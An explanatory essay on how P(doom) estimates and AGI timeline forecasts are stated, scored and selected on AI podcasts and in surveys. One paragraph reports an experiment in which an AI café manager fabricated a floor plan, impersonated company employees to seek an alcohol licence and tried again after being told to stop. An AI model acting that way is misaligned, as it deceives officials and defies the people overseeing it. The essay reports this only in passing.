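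A commenter on Christiano's post divided Buterin's 9% by his 12% and thought the result, 75%, was far too high. The commenter's own figures, 10% for extinction by 2050 and 60% for doom, give 17%. Christiano's figures, 20% for mass death and 46% for an irreversibly damaged future, give at most 43%. The result is probably lower, since the death of most people need not mean extinction and powerful AI might not arrive in time to kill anyone by 2050. The commenter suspected that Buterin, on reflection, would keep his 9% and raise his 12%.

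Buterin may instead have used "doom" to mean little more than extinction. In that case the 75% is mostly a claim about timing, that three-quarters of the danger falls before 2050, which is unsurprising from someone who expects powerful AI soon. We can't tell from the two numbers which he meant. Both numbers are also rough, and small changes to them change the result a lot. If he had said 8% and 15% on another day, without really changing his mind, the result would have been 53%.

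### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton's row in the Wikipedia table has two figures, 10–20% (labelled "all-things-considered") and over 50% (labelled "independent impression"). An independent impression is what a person would conclude from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered view also takes into account that other informed people disagree.

Suppose someone's own reasoning leads to 50%, but colleagues they respect say 5% on average. If they give their own reasoning a weight of 22% and their colleagues' opinion 78%, they arrive at about 15%. The weights are made up, but the example shows that a person can sincerely hold both a number above 50% and a number below 20%.

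Somebody who can consult only one expert will usually want the all-things-considered number, because it uses more information. Independent impressions are better for combining the opinions of many experts, because all-things-considered numbers already include other experts' opinions, and a popular view would be counted many times. Almost no other row in the table is labeled with the kind of number it contains, so averaging the column would mix the two kinds.

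*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, also quotes Hinton twice. At a question-and-answer session in April 2024, he said that "the risk is more than 50%, of the existential threat". (Wikipedia dates what appears to be the same session to June, probably because METR posted the video then.) In the other quotation, he says that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. This is probably the most useful of his numbers because it has a deadline, a definite outcome and an audience. Axios mentioned only the 10–20% estimate.

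When a reader asked whether Christiano's 2023 estimates took efforts at prevention into account, he replied that they were "all-things-considered estimates" that accounted for people doing their best to prevent the risk. He was talking about what people will do rather than what other experts believe. In his September 2026 statement, he uses the same phrase for the 4% and the 15% without explaining it.

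### What surveys add

A survey at least asks many people the same question. AI Impacts' 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked for the chance that advances in AI lead to human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%.

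The survey's mean of 14.4% is far above its median of 5% because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Five invented answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 54% have the same mean and median. The online creator who deferred to experts and remembered an average risk of 10% to 20% was probably thinking of this survey's mean. He could have deferred to the same experts and said 5%, the median answer.

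The wording of the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned different versions to different groups. A version without the 100-year limit also had a median of 5%, but when the question asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control" advanced AI, the median was 10%. That median should be no higher than the one for the broader question, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to extinction.

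Each group saw only one version, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves, and chance may explain some of the gap. But the 2022 AI Impacts survey had shown the same pattern. The most plausible explanation is that people find an outcome more likely once someone has told them how it might happen. Podcast hosts constantly take guests through such scenarios. A guest who has just spent half an hour describing how an AI system could seize power may well give a higher number than they would have given in the first five minutes, and a table that lists the number will omit the discussion that preceded it.

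Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. Bove cites one, published by Stanford University in April 2023, in which 36% of researchers said that leaving important decisions to AI could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". This result is easy to misremember as a 36% chance of such a catastrophe.

There is little newer evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts and reported in 2025 that 78% of them thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That result reflects attitudes but doesn't update the 5% figure. In December 2026, Wikipedia's article on P(doom) still relied on the 2023 survey, whose respondents answered about seven months after GPT-4's release. That survey is too old to cite for what AI researchers believe now.

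### Is it worth asking for a number?

The main argument for asking for a number is that words are even vaguer. In the autumn of 2026, Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control (4% over one year), a "high risk" of a takeover (about 50% over three years on the fastest path, and lower otherwise) and a "very real possibility" that AI would upend his listeners' lives (perhaps 20%). Few listeners could have guessed from the words alone that the "very real possibility" was five times as likely as the "meaningful risk".

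Numbers also help people find out where they disagree. The reader who had believed the two views were much further apart learned that Christiano's 46% was not so far from 80–90%. Because Buterin gave numbers, people can ask him what he thinks happens in the other quarter of his doom scenarios.

It might seem that numbers also let people keep score. Christiano's 4% is suitable for this, since it has a deadline in September 2027. But if the year passes without a loss of control, that will hardly help anyone choose between his estimate and a rival's 10%. The first forecaster gave the safe outcome a probability of 96% and the second gave it 90%, and

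$$\frac{0.96}{0.90} \approx 1.07$$

so an observer should move only very slightly towards the first. Against a rival who had said 50%, the ratio would be 1.92, which is still modest. A loss of control would be much stronger evidence, but the people who lived through it would have more urgent things to do than compare forecasts. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability are easier to check.

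One argument against asking guests for a probability of catastrophe is that little goes into many of the answers. A commenter on Christiano's post gave estimates similar to his, and guessed that they were similar mainly because explicit probabilities carry so little information on this subject. The commenter also assigned 33% to the possibility that events would fit none of the categories. Hosts who ask for a guest's P(doom) rarely offer that option, and no row in Wikipedia's table includes it.

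Critics also say that giving a P(doom) mostly signals membership of a group that takes AI risk seriously. They are partly right, and shows also use the numbers as advertising. In July 2026, The Cognitive Revolution released *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), a two-hour conversation with the researcher David Dalrymple about his plans for alignment. Its full title includes the phrase "why His p(Doom) is Down to 5%". People who see only the listing learn that his estimate fell to 5%, but not what it was before or what he counts as doom.

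The objection with the largest practical consequences is that outsiders hear these numbers differently from people inside AI labs. In September 2026, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company, wrote a post that drew over 110 million views, and Hubinger publicly supported it with his own estimate. Axios explained that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Everyone else hears something more like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

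This is a reason for speakers to be more careful, but not for interviewers to stop asking. If a researcher believes the chance is one in ten, the public has understood correctly, and alarm is a sensible reaction. But "10%" is a bad way to say "I have no idea", and interviewers should find out whether the researcher means that by asking if 2% or 40% would have sounded just as reasonable.

Most of the confusion over these figures would disappear if hosts asked what would happen, by when, and on what assumptions. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2026, Patel checked that Christiano meant AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity within 6 to 12 months before asking how likely he thought this was. Christiano then explained, without prompting, how the number would change if developers took no precautions. The headline the next day still read "about 10%", but readers can quickly find out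 from the transcript what the 10% refers to. To interpret the figure from the 2023 Bankless episode, they would need the recording, Christiano's written answer and several of the comments underneath it.

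## Spoken forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

To score a prediction about when AI will reach some level of ability, people need an event, a date, a probability, and a test that both sides would accept. If the event is "AI agents will do an intern's work," the test might be to ask twenty managers who have supervised both whether they would rather have the agent or another intern. In interviews, guests usually give a date but leave at least one of the other three vague.

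The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, shows why the probability matters:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened by the date and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. The formula also discourages exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but says $p$, the score they should expect is

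$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Podcast guests face no such penalty, and a bold number makes a better episode title than an honest 35%.

### Karpathy's decade

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (17 October 2025), Patel asked Karpathy why he called this the decade of agents. Karpathy said he was reacting to other people's talk of a "year of agents", which he thought was over-prediction. "We'll be working with these things for a decade," he said, and they would keep getting better. This forecast is vague, since it would be true whether agents became useful in 2026 or 2034.

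Patel then asked what would take a decade, and Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." He described an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire" and asked Patel to consider when he would prefer an agent to the people who worked for him. Karpathy said Patel wouldn't yet, because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers properly, handled too little besides text, and didn't remember what people told them. He said, "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues."

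The slogan became a forecast with an event, a date and the beginnings of a test only after a follow-up question. Patel next asked why it would take a decade and not one year or fifty. Karpathy said the problems seemed difficult but solvable and that, based on his 15 years or so in the field, "it just feels like a decade to me". He answered frankly but gave no probability. If the agents don't arrive by 2035, his Brier score would be 0.25 if he meant a 50% chance and 0.81 if he meant 90%. It is also unclear whether agents that arrived in 2028 would prove him wrong.

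The episode title replaces agents with AGI. About an hour later in the interview, Karpathy defined AGI as a system that can do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better", and gave no date in that answer. He complained that people now leave physical work out of the definition, which he called a major concession. He later said he expected AI to take over digital work first and physical work some time afterwards. Taken literally, his definition means AGI would come later than his agents, but the title gives AGI the date he gave for agents. He may not have used the terms that strictly, though.

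### Four readings of one episode

On 20 October, Fortune (2025) presented the interview as reassurance for people who feared that agents would take their jobs, and quoted the sentence about a decade of work. The next day, another Fortune (2025) article, about the stock market, quoted Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs a company that aggregates prediction markets: "If this Karpathy interview doesn't pop the AI bubble, nothing will."

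ctoth, a user of the forum Hacker News, posted the episode under a heading close to Karpathy's own words, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. FlowHunt's *The Decade of AI Agents*, a post on a software vendor's blog, departs much further from his words and reports that he put AGI "approximately 10 to 15 years away". The extra five years may have come from his remark about his 15 years of experience.

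Few commentators asked what Karpathy meant by an agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) did, because he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. He pointed out that Karpathy's definition differed from the one Willison preferred, so they disagreed less than it seemed.

Karpathy's use of the word "slop" spread even more widely than his forecast of a decade. He said the industry was trying to pretend that AI coding was amazing when it was slop, but a few sentences later he said, "The models are amazing." The first remark made a better headline, though both fit his view that the tools were impressive and unfinished.

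In a post on X that Mowshowitz quotes, Karpathy clarified that his timelines were "5-10X pessimistic" compared with what one would hear at an AI house party in San Francisco, but still quite optimistic compared with "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". If his own figure is ten years, the people at the party expect one or two. Most of Mowshowitz's acquaintances expected four to ten, so Karpathy's timeline would be between one and two and a half times as long as theirs. The comparison is a good guide to Karpathy's mood but a poor forecast, because it doesn't specify an event and its meaning depends on whose expectations he is comparing with his own.

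John Coogan, who hosts a technology podcast, noticed that Sam Altman had made a forecast similar to Karpathy's a year earlier. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, which would be the end of 2032. People thought Altman sounded optimistic and Karpathy pessimistic, although their dates were close and Altman meant something far more capable than the intern-like AI Karpathy described. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the anti-hype position, since a decade might well be too little time to prepare.

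### What agents could do a year later

Karpathy changed his mind about agents within weeks. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* summarises a long post he wrote about three months after the interview. He had written about 80% of his code by hand in November, but agents wrote about 80% of it in December. He thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In a March 2026 interview, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, Sarah Guo recalled him saying that he had to spend 16 hours a day directing his agents, and he spoke of a "huge unlock". Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that he again dated the turning point to December 2025 in a talk with the investment firm Sequoia.

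In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin says that Karpathy "completely reversed his view". Karpathy's description of agents did reverse, but it is harder to tell whether his forecast did, because The Decoder reports no new date. It does report that agents still build on wrong assumptions without checking them, don't ask when they are confused, and make the mistakes of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev". That last phrase compares agents to a kind of employee, and Karpathy had earlier said they were a decade away from being employees.

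Karpathy's October answer contains two possible tests, which gave different results by 2026. The first is whether you would rather have the agent do the work. By December, Karpathy preferred this for most of his own programming. The second is whether developers have worked through "all of those issues", including the lack of lasting memory. When agents suddenly became useful, Wiblin could see no progress at all on continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Karpathy had treated the missing abilities as the reason agents didn't work, which turned out to be wrong for programming. Developers could still take until 2035 to resolve all the issues he listed.

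Interns also do work other than programming, and there the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI and human answers to well-specified tasks from 44 professions. At its release in September 2025, the best models beat the human about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. Those graders were themselves AI models, but the same kind of grader had favoured the humans less than a year earlier. On AA-Briefcase, which gives models a month's worth of messy office work, Fable completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

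Wiblin also points out that METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who have never seen the software before. An employee who knew it well might need much less time, perhaps a tenth in some cases. The time horizons therefore compare agents with people who are more like new staff than staff who know the software.

In the most ambitious test, Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Mona, the AI managing the café, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no way to cook them. It made up the floor plan in its application for outdoor seating. It also posed as an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

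Most companies would dismiss an intern for the alcohol licence alone. But interns have a boss, and nobody expects them to run a café, so this is a higher standard than Karpathy's. All of these results date from July 2026 or earlier, so agents could do at least this much by the end of the year.

Many programmers define an agent more loosely, as any model that uses tools step by step to reach a goal. Such agents already existed in October 2025, when Karpathy was using them every day and called them extremely impressive. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations from early 2026 in which agents finished software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Depending on the definition, the agents Karpathy forecast had arrived before he spoke, arrived two months later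 for one kind of work, or had yet to arrive in full.

### Christiano and the Dyson sphere

Two years before the Karpathy episode, Christiano gave a forecast that comes much closer to being scorable. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked him when there would be AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, an imagined structure that captures most of a star's energy. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He said 2030 was six years and three months away, and the episode dates from autumn 2023, so he must have meant the start of 2030.

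Christiano's forecast is hard to check because nobody can observe that an AI is *able* to build a Dyson sphere. He himself found the question slightly odd, since the answer depends on a huge amount of industry as well as on intelligence. But he also said that having the sphere by 2030 would probably require AI doing human jobs within three or four years, which is easier to check. His 15% is therefore also roughly his chance of AI doing human jobs by late 2027. If that doesn't happen, his Brier score will be 0.0225, and if it does, 0.7225.

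Christiano's chance of job-ready AI by 2030 must have been higher than 15%, because that date allows two more years for the same thing. Patel's description of the episode gives "relatively modest timelines (40% by 2040, 15% by 2030)" without saying what event they refer to. Anyone who copies those figures into a list of AGI dates will make Christiano look more sceptical than he was. In the same conversation, he said he sympathised more with people who ask how it could *not* happen in three years than with people who rule it out within eight.

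The 40% is shakier than the 15%. In the automatic transcript, Christiano calls both "cash numbers from six months ago or nine months ago". He presumably said "cached", meaning that he was repeating earlier estimates without recalculating them. When Patel kept asking how they fitted together, Christiano guessed that models two generations after GPT-4 had a 50% chance of being smart enough for most human jobs and, if so, a 50% chance of being usable without much extra engineering. Together these give 25%, before allowing for delays. Rebuilding the forecast from estimates like these gave him about 60% by 2040. He said that all the numbers were made up and that he had no idea whether he would prefer 60% or 40% on reflection.

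The choice of number affects how the forecast is scored. If the event happens by 2040, the 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the 60% forecast gets 0.16, where lower is better. If it doesn't happen, the scores swap. A written forecast would probably have included only one of the two numbers, and readers would have taken it more seriously than Christiano did.

Even a well-defined forecast goes out of date without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that 2030 arrives with no AI capable of building the sphere. The chance of getting one during the following decade, going by Christiano's original numbers, is then

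$$\frac{40\% - 15\%}{100\% - 15\%} \approx 29\%$$

because the 15% he gave to the years before 2030 has gone. A writer who still quoted "40% by 2040" in 2031 would be quoting him accurately and giving a number that he could no longer hold.

### Fifteen years of AGI dates

In the last chapter of *The Scaling Era*, guests' predictions of when AGI will arrive range from 2025 to 2040. According to a footnote, each interviewee defines AGI differently. Part of the range comes from these definitions and part from Patel interviewing his guests at different times, so it doesn't measure how much they disagree.

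A third problem is that a single year can't show how unsure the speaker is. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post from June 2026, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The middle half of this one person's forecast, using one definition of AGI, spans 18 years, a wider range than all the book's guests gave together. On a podcast, the same person could reasonably have answered "it could be 2027" or "probably the mid-2030s", depending on how the host put the question. If two guests gave those answers, a reader would see a gap of seven or eight years, even though their forecasts might be the same.

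### One forecaster, several dates

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His forecasts are unusually easy to track because he writes them down. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions for the next five years. He had meant to continue to AGI but "chickened out", as he admits in introducing *AI 2027*, the scenario that he and his colleagues there released in April 2025.

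Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blog post announcing the scenario, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", although the year in the title looks like a prediction. Part of the complication is that a forecaster's most likely single year can come well before their median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

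At the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for what his group calls an Automated Coder was late 2029. Kokotajlo (2026) moved it to mid-2028 on 2 April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The AI Futures Project later reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* observed that the group's dates now lay between its original ones and those from the end of 2025. Because the forecasts had moved later and then partly back, the newest available episode isn't always the best guide. An interview with Kokotajlo from the spring of 2025 might be closer to his opinion a year later than one from that December.

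Listeners can't learn any of this from an old recording. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, she began by playing the soundtrack of a video about *AI 2027* and told people who already knew the scenario to skip ahead about 35 minutes. Someone who finds the episode in late 2026 will spend that time listening to a scenario from April 2025.

Old episodes keep their titles and descriptions, and changing what a guest says in the transcript would falsify the record. Guests usually revise their forecasts somewhere else, in a blog post, on X or in a forum comment. In March 2026, Christiano wrote that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends, but the page for his 2023 episode still describes his "relatively modest timelines" in the present tense. The phrase "a decade away" in Karpathy's title also has no fixed end date, so someone who reads it in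 October 2026 will naturally think of 2036.

Hosts sometimes change their own forecasts. In January 2026, Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* set out to explain why experts' timelines had grown longer. By July he thought it might be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". He brought his own dates forward by about a year and partly withdrew his January claim that AI was on course to become uneconomical because models needed more and more computing power to answer each question. A later analysis had found that the AI's cost stayed at about 3% of a person's even as the tasks grew longer. Both episodes are online, and their titles differ by only one digit.

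### Spoken and written forecasts compared

| Forecast | Event | Date | Probability | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, spoken, October 2025 | Agents as good as an employee or intern | About 2035 | None | Would a manager prefer the agent? |
| Christiano, spoken, 2023 | AI capable of building a Dyson sphere | 2030; 2040 | 15%; 40% or 60% | None for the ability itself |
| Wiblin, scripted video, July 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | 2026; 2027; 2028 | "Shocked"; "imaginable"; "plausible" | Does an AI company still need human researchers? |
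| Kokotajlo, written, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | 50% | Would a company give up its engineers before its AI? |
| Astral Codex Ten, written, June 2026 | AGI | 2027; 2034; 2045 | 25%; 50%; 75% | Depends on the definition of AGI |

The written forecasts are more complete, mainly because they include probabilities, but their tests aren't obviously better. Kokotajlo defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is precise, but no company is likely to face that choice, so somebody would have to ask managers what they *would* do. Karpathy's test is looser, but it has the advantage that people choose every day between giving work to an agent and doing it themselves.

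Written forecasts can also be unsettled. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster placed his views between those of Kokotajlo and a colleague, then looked more closely at his own numbers and reported that what he had just written wasn't accurate. "My views aren't that stable on reflection," he added. But his correction is attached to the original statement, where readers will see it. A podcast guest who has second thoughts after the recording can't add a correction this way unless the show lets guests revise the transcript.

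A maintained written forecast, if there is one, is a better source than an interview for a person's current date. Interviews are more useful for learning how firmly someone holds a number and why. Patel's questions showed that Karpathy's decade came from intuition and that Christiano's 40% could as easily have been 60%, which they might not have volunteered in writing. The reasons given in interviews will also stay useful after the dates in the table have passed. For example, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from August 2026, the Oxford researcher goes through 14 common mistakes, starting with the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing.

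### Who keeps score?

No study appears to have scored a large set of forecasts from podcasts, and the existing checks are informal. In 2025, Scott Alexander reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and wrote, "He got it all right," before listing exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, roughly two years earlier than he expected. He had also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that hadn't happened. Alexander had some reason to be generous, since he had helped write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

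The AI Prophecy Index, a website that grades public figures' predictions with the help of AI, covers many more people and is much less reliable. One entry grades a claim attributed to the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra that using current models as agents is riskier than training larger models. The assessment cites companies' wide deployment of agents between 2024 and 2026, which shows that agents became common but not which activity was riskier. The site labels its grades as AI-assisted and advises readers to check the linked source.

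A proper study would have to start with whole episodes, because people mostly remember the predictions that were spectacularly right or wrong. Two readers could go through every interview that a few shows released in, say, 2023, and write down each prediction before looking up what happened. They would probably have to set many aside for lacking a date or a clear event. The proportion set aside would also be a useful result, because it would show how many of the apparent forecasts on these shows could never be proved wrong.

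## Who is interviewed, by whom, and with what interests

Bardoonii, a pseudonymous developer, built a tool to search 1,259 hours of podcasts about AI safety, covering 392 episodes of shows including 80,000 Hours, AXRP, the Dwarkesh Podcast and The Inside View. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* (Bardoonii, 2026) presents the estimates found in that search as a map of the disagreement. The video maker Rob Miles gave the highest estimate, 90–99%. Sundar Pichai of Google, at about 10%, and the philosopher Will MacAskill, at 10–20%, were near the bottom.

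A commenter on *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* objected that people who go on AI safety podcasts, or even use the term P(doom), tend to give higher estimates than people who don't. The commenter also disliked the remark that MacAskill's estimate was among the lowest "in serious circles", which implied that anyone with a lower estimate wasn't serious. Bardoonii conceded both points, saying that the range was accurate for these shows but that Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and others who reject the framing seldom appear on them, and when they do, they dispute the premise and don't give a number. Bardoonii then asked readers for episodes with guests whose estimates were below 5%.

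The concession describes two separate filters, which together can greatly distort the results. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI. Podcasts invite 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others, which makes 90 worried guests and 70 others. If 80% of the worried guests give a number and only 20% of the others do, the search finds 72 numbers from worried guests and 14 from others. Worried researchers make up 30% of the field but 84% of the results. These figures are made up, but the gap at the low end is real. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half of the researchers gave 5% or less, so the typical researcher's answer is below the bottom of Bardoonii's range.

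One of the numbers also looks wrong. The post lists both Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo at about 20% and calls this the lowest on the *AI 2027* team. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI unless companies slow down substantially, which is hard to reconcile with 20%. He and Alexander gave Patel a joint interview, so the search may have attributed one guest's answer to both.

Some guests on other shows put the risk of extinction below 5%. The economist Noah Smith put it at 0.1% on Doom Debates in December 2025. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) is an interview with a sceptic for the magazine Quillette, whose listeners could come away with the opposite impression of where expert opinion lies. Adding such shows to the search would bring in lower estimates, but the collection still wouldn't be representative, because Quillette picks its guests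 too.

### The sceptics missing from The Scaling Era

Patel's book has the same gap. An American Affairs essay notes that *The Scaling Era* leaves out LeCun, who has called large language models a dead end, and Gary Marcus, who has long argued that scaling will hit fundamental limits. The main dissenter in the book is François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of whether AI systems can solve unfamiliar puzzles. The essay calls the book "a community talking to itself" but still considers it valuable. A book of interviews with insiders can reasonably leave out outsiders, but citing it as evidence of what experts in general think is misleading.

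The essay also argues that the guests' disagreements count against the suspicion of hype, since hype would sound more uniform. But Patel mostly invites people who already take very powerful AI seriously, so their disagreements about dates, methods and dangers are no evidence that this shared view is right.

The podcast has a wider range of guests than the book. In April 2025, two weeks after the *AI 2027* episode, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in an episode called "AGI is still 30 years away". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, appeared that September and argued that language models are a dead end. Eight days later Patel released an episode with his own thoughts on the interview, which suggests the criticism had made him think. Karpathy, who spoke of a "decade of agents", appeared in October.

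American Affairs doesn't consider this much of a correction, because in its view Karpathy and Sutton are only disputing whether AI leads to a singularity within years or merely becomes a trillion-dollar industry. That seems a little unfair to Sutton, who objects to the method the whole industry is betting on. But neither LeCun nor Marcus appears in the Dwarkesh Podcast's list of 100 episodes from March 2023 to October 2026. Readers who want their side can find LeCun on the Lex Fridman Podcast, for instance, and Marcus on Doom Debates.

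### Twenty recent guests

The table below counts a small sample of guests. The AXRP column covers the guests of episodes 41 to 50, released between mid-2025 and August 2026. The Dwarkesh column covers the guests of seven episodes about AI released between 11 August and 27 November 2026. It leaves out two historians and an episode about the future of computer chips. Each column happens to contain ten people.

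| | AXRP | Dwarkesh Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | | |
| Company that builds general AI models | 2 | 4 |
| Other company in the AI business | 2 | 2 |
| Nonprofit for AI safety, evaluation or forecasting | 4 | 4 |
| University | 2 | 0 |
| **View of AI risk** | | |
| Worried | 5 | 4 |
| Doubtful | 0 | 1 |
| Not stated | 5 | 5 |

A guest's employer means their main employer when the episode came out. The rule for classifying guests' views uses only the episode's title, description and chapter list. A guest counts as worried if these present AI taking over, or people seizing power with its help, as a danger to prepare for. A guest counts as doubtful if these present the guest as thinking such a takeover or seizure of power unlikely.

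Two guests are hard to classify. Guive Assadi argued in *48* (Filan, 2026) for giving AI systems property rights. He counts as worried because one chapter covers how he thinks an existential catastrophe could happen, but he is also chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to the leading AI companies. Noam Brown of OpenAI counts as "not stated", although Patel asked him how anyone will know when alignment is solved. Reclassifying either guest would change a row's count by one.

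On the Dwarkesh Podcast, all four worried guests (Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra, Christiano and Kokotajlo) work for nonprofits, and the other six work for companies. Company employees may keep their worries to themselves, or worried employees may leave, as Christiano and Kokotajlo both left OpenAI. The classification rule is also partly responsible, since a biography that mentions research on "loss-of-control risks", as Cotra's does, is enough to classify a guest as worried, whatever she says in the interview. The pattern is weaker on AXRP, where one of the worried guests works for Google DeepMind and another for Mechanize.

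The two shows also draw on the same small circle of people. METR and the AI Futures Project each had one guest in both columns, and METR now employs Filan. Three of Patel's ten guests had already been on AXRP. Greenblatt was working on an outside investigation of OpenAI's agents when Patel interviewed him in August 2026, and Cotra, who co-wrote that investigation, appeared on Patel's show three weeks later. Their interviews are therefore not independent sources.

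Twenty people are too few for meaningful percentages, and a different period would show a different mix of guests. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Patel interviewed the heads of Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence, xAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. None of the ten guests counted here heads such a company.

### How hosts find their guests

Filan's guests are largely self-selected, since people who see no existential risk have little reason to come on a show about reducing it. He asks listeners for donations, so he does not depend on advertisers, but he may lose income if he disappoints an audience that cares about safety.

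Patel's main test for choosing a guest is whether he would enjoy spending one or two weeks reading everything the person has written. In the question-and-answer episode for his book, he said that influential people often ask to come on and that he mostly turns them down. Famous guests don't bring the largest audiences. His most popular guest by far was the historian Sarah Paine, followed by David Reich, who studies ancient DNA, and then Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

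This makes him less dependent on chief executives than one might expect, though he also said he first saw the podcast as a viable business while selling advertisements for a Zuckerberg episode. He may depend more on his friends. He told Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, both Anthropic researchers and repeat guests, that all the podcast's output came from them and a couple of other people feeding him ideas, partly through a group chat. He was presumably being generous. Still, if he fell out with them he would lose much of his help in preparing questions, compared with a single episode if he annoyed a chief executive.

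Confidentiality also affects the choice of guests. For *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September 2026 discussion of AI systems that improve themselves, Patel (2026) chose three friends from "open-ish" companies because they could speak on the record. They were John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. Researchers at more secretive companies may know more, but they often can't discuss it.

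Patel first asked why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Millidge suggested that AI might keep mastering whatever people turn into a test while still failing in the real world, but he thought this unlikely. Schulman agreed about the obstacle and said that each new model amazes people for a month and then begins to feel dumb. These objections are useful and carry some weight because they come from people who train models, but someone who believed them would usually defend them at greater length.

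### Employers, sponsors and investments

When the head of a company gives an interview, listeners can't reliably separate the person's opinion from the company's position. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* deals with this by flagging people who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced AI. It adds that the flag concerns professional constraints and isn't an accusation of dishonesty.

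With such a flag, readers know to be careful but not which way to adjust the number. A chief executive might understate the danger to avoid regulation or overstate it to make the product seem powerful. The flag also leaves out smaller interests, such as an employee's shares. Safety organisations have interests too, since their donors give because they think the danger is serious. The Future of Life Institute hosts its page for *What the Hugging Face Incident Reveals About AI Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 episode with Connor Leahy, on a site where it also promotes its campaigns and invites visitors to take action.

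Statements that go against a speaker's interests deserve more weight. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board when he told Patel that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. That would probably cost OpenAI money, at least if its rivals didn't also pause. The episode's description says he was speaking as a private citizen, so OpenAI hadn't endorsed his views. But as a director he still had to keep the company's secrets, which makes what he left out harder to interpret.

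Sponsors are easier to identify because hosts have to name them. Crusoe, a cloud company that uses Nvidia's chips, sponsored Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jensen Huang*, an interview with Nvidia's chief executive. Scale AI, which sells data and services to AI developers, sponsored the *AI 2027* episode, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Grok Bot, a product of Elon Musk's xAI, sponsored the interview with Brown, who works for xAI's rival OpenAI.

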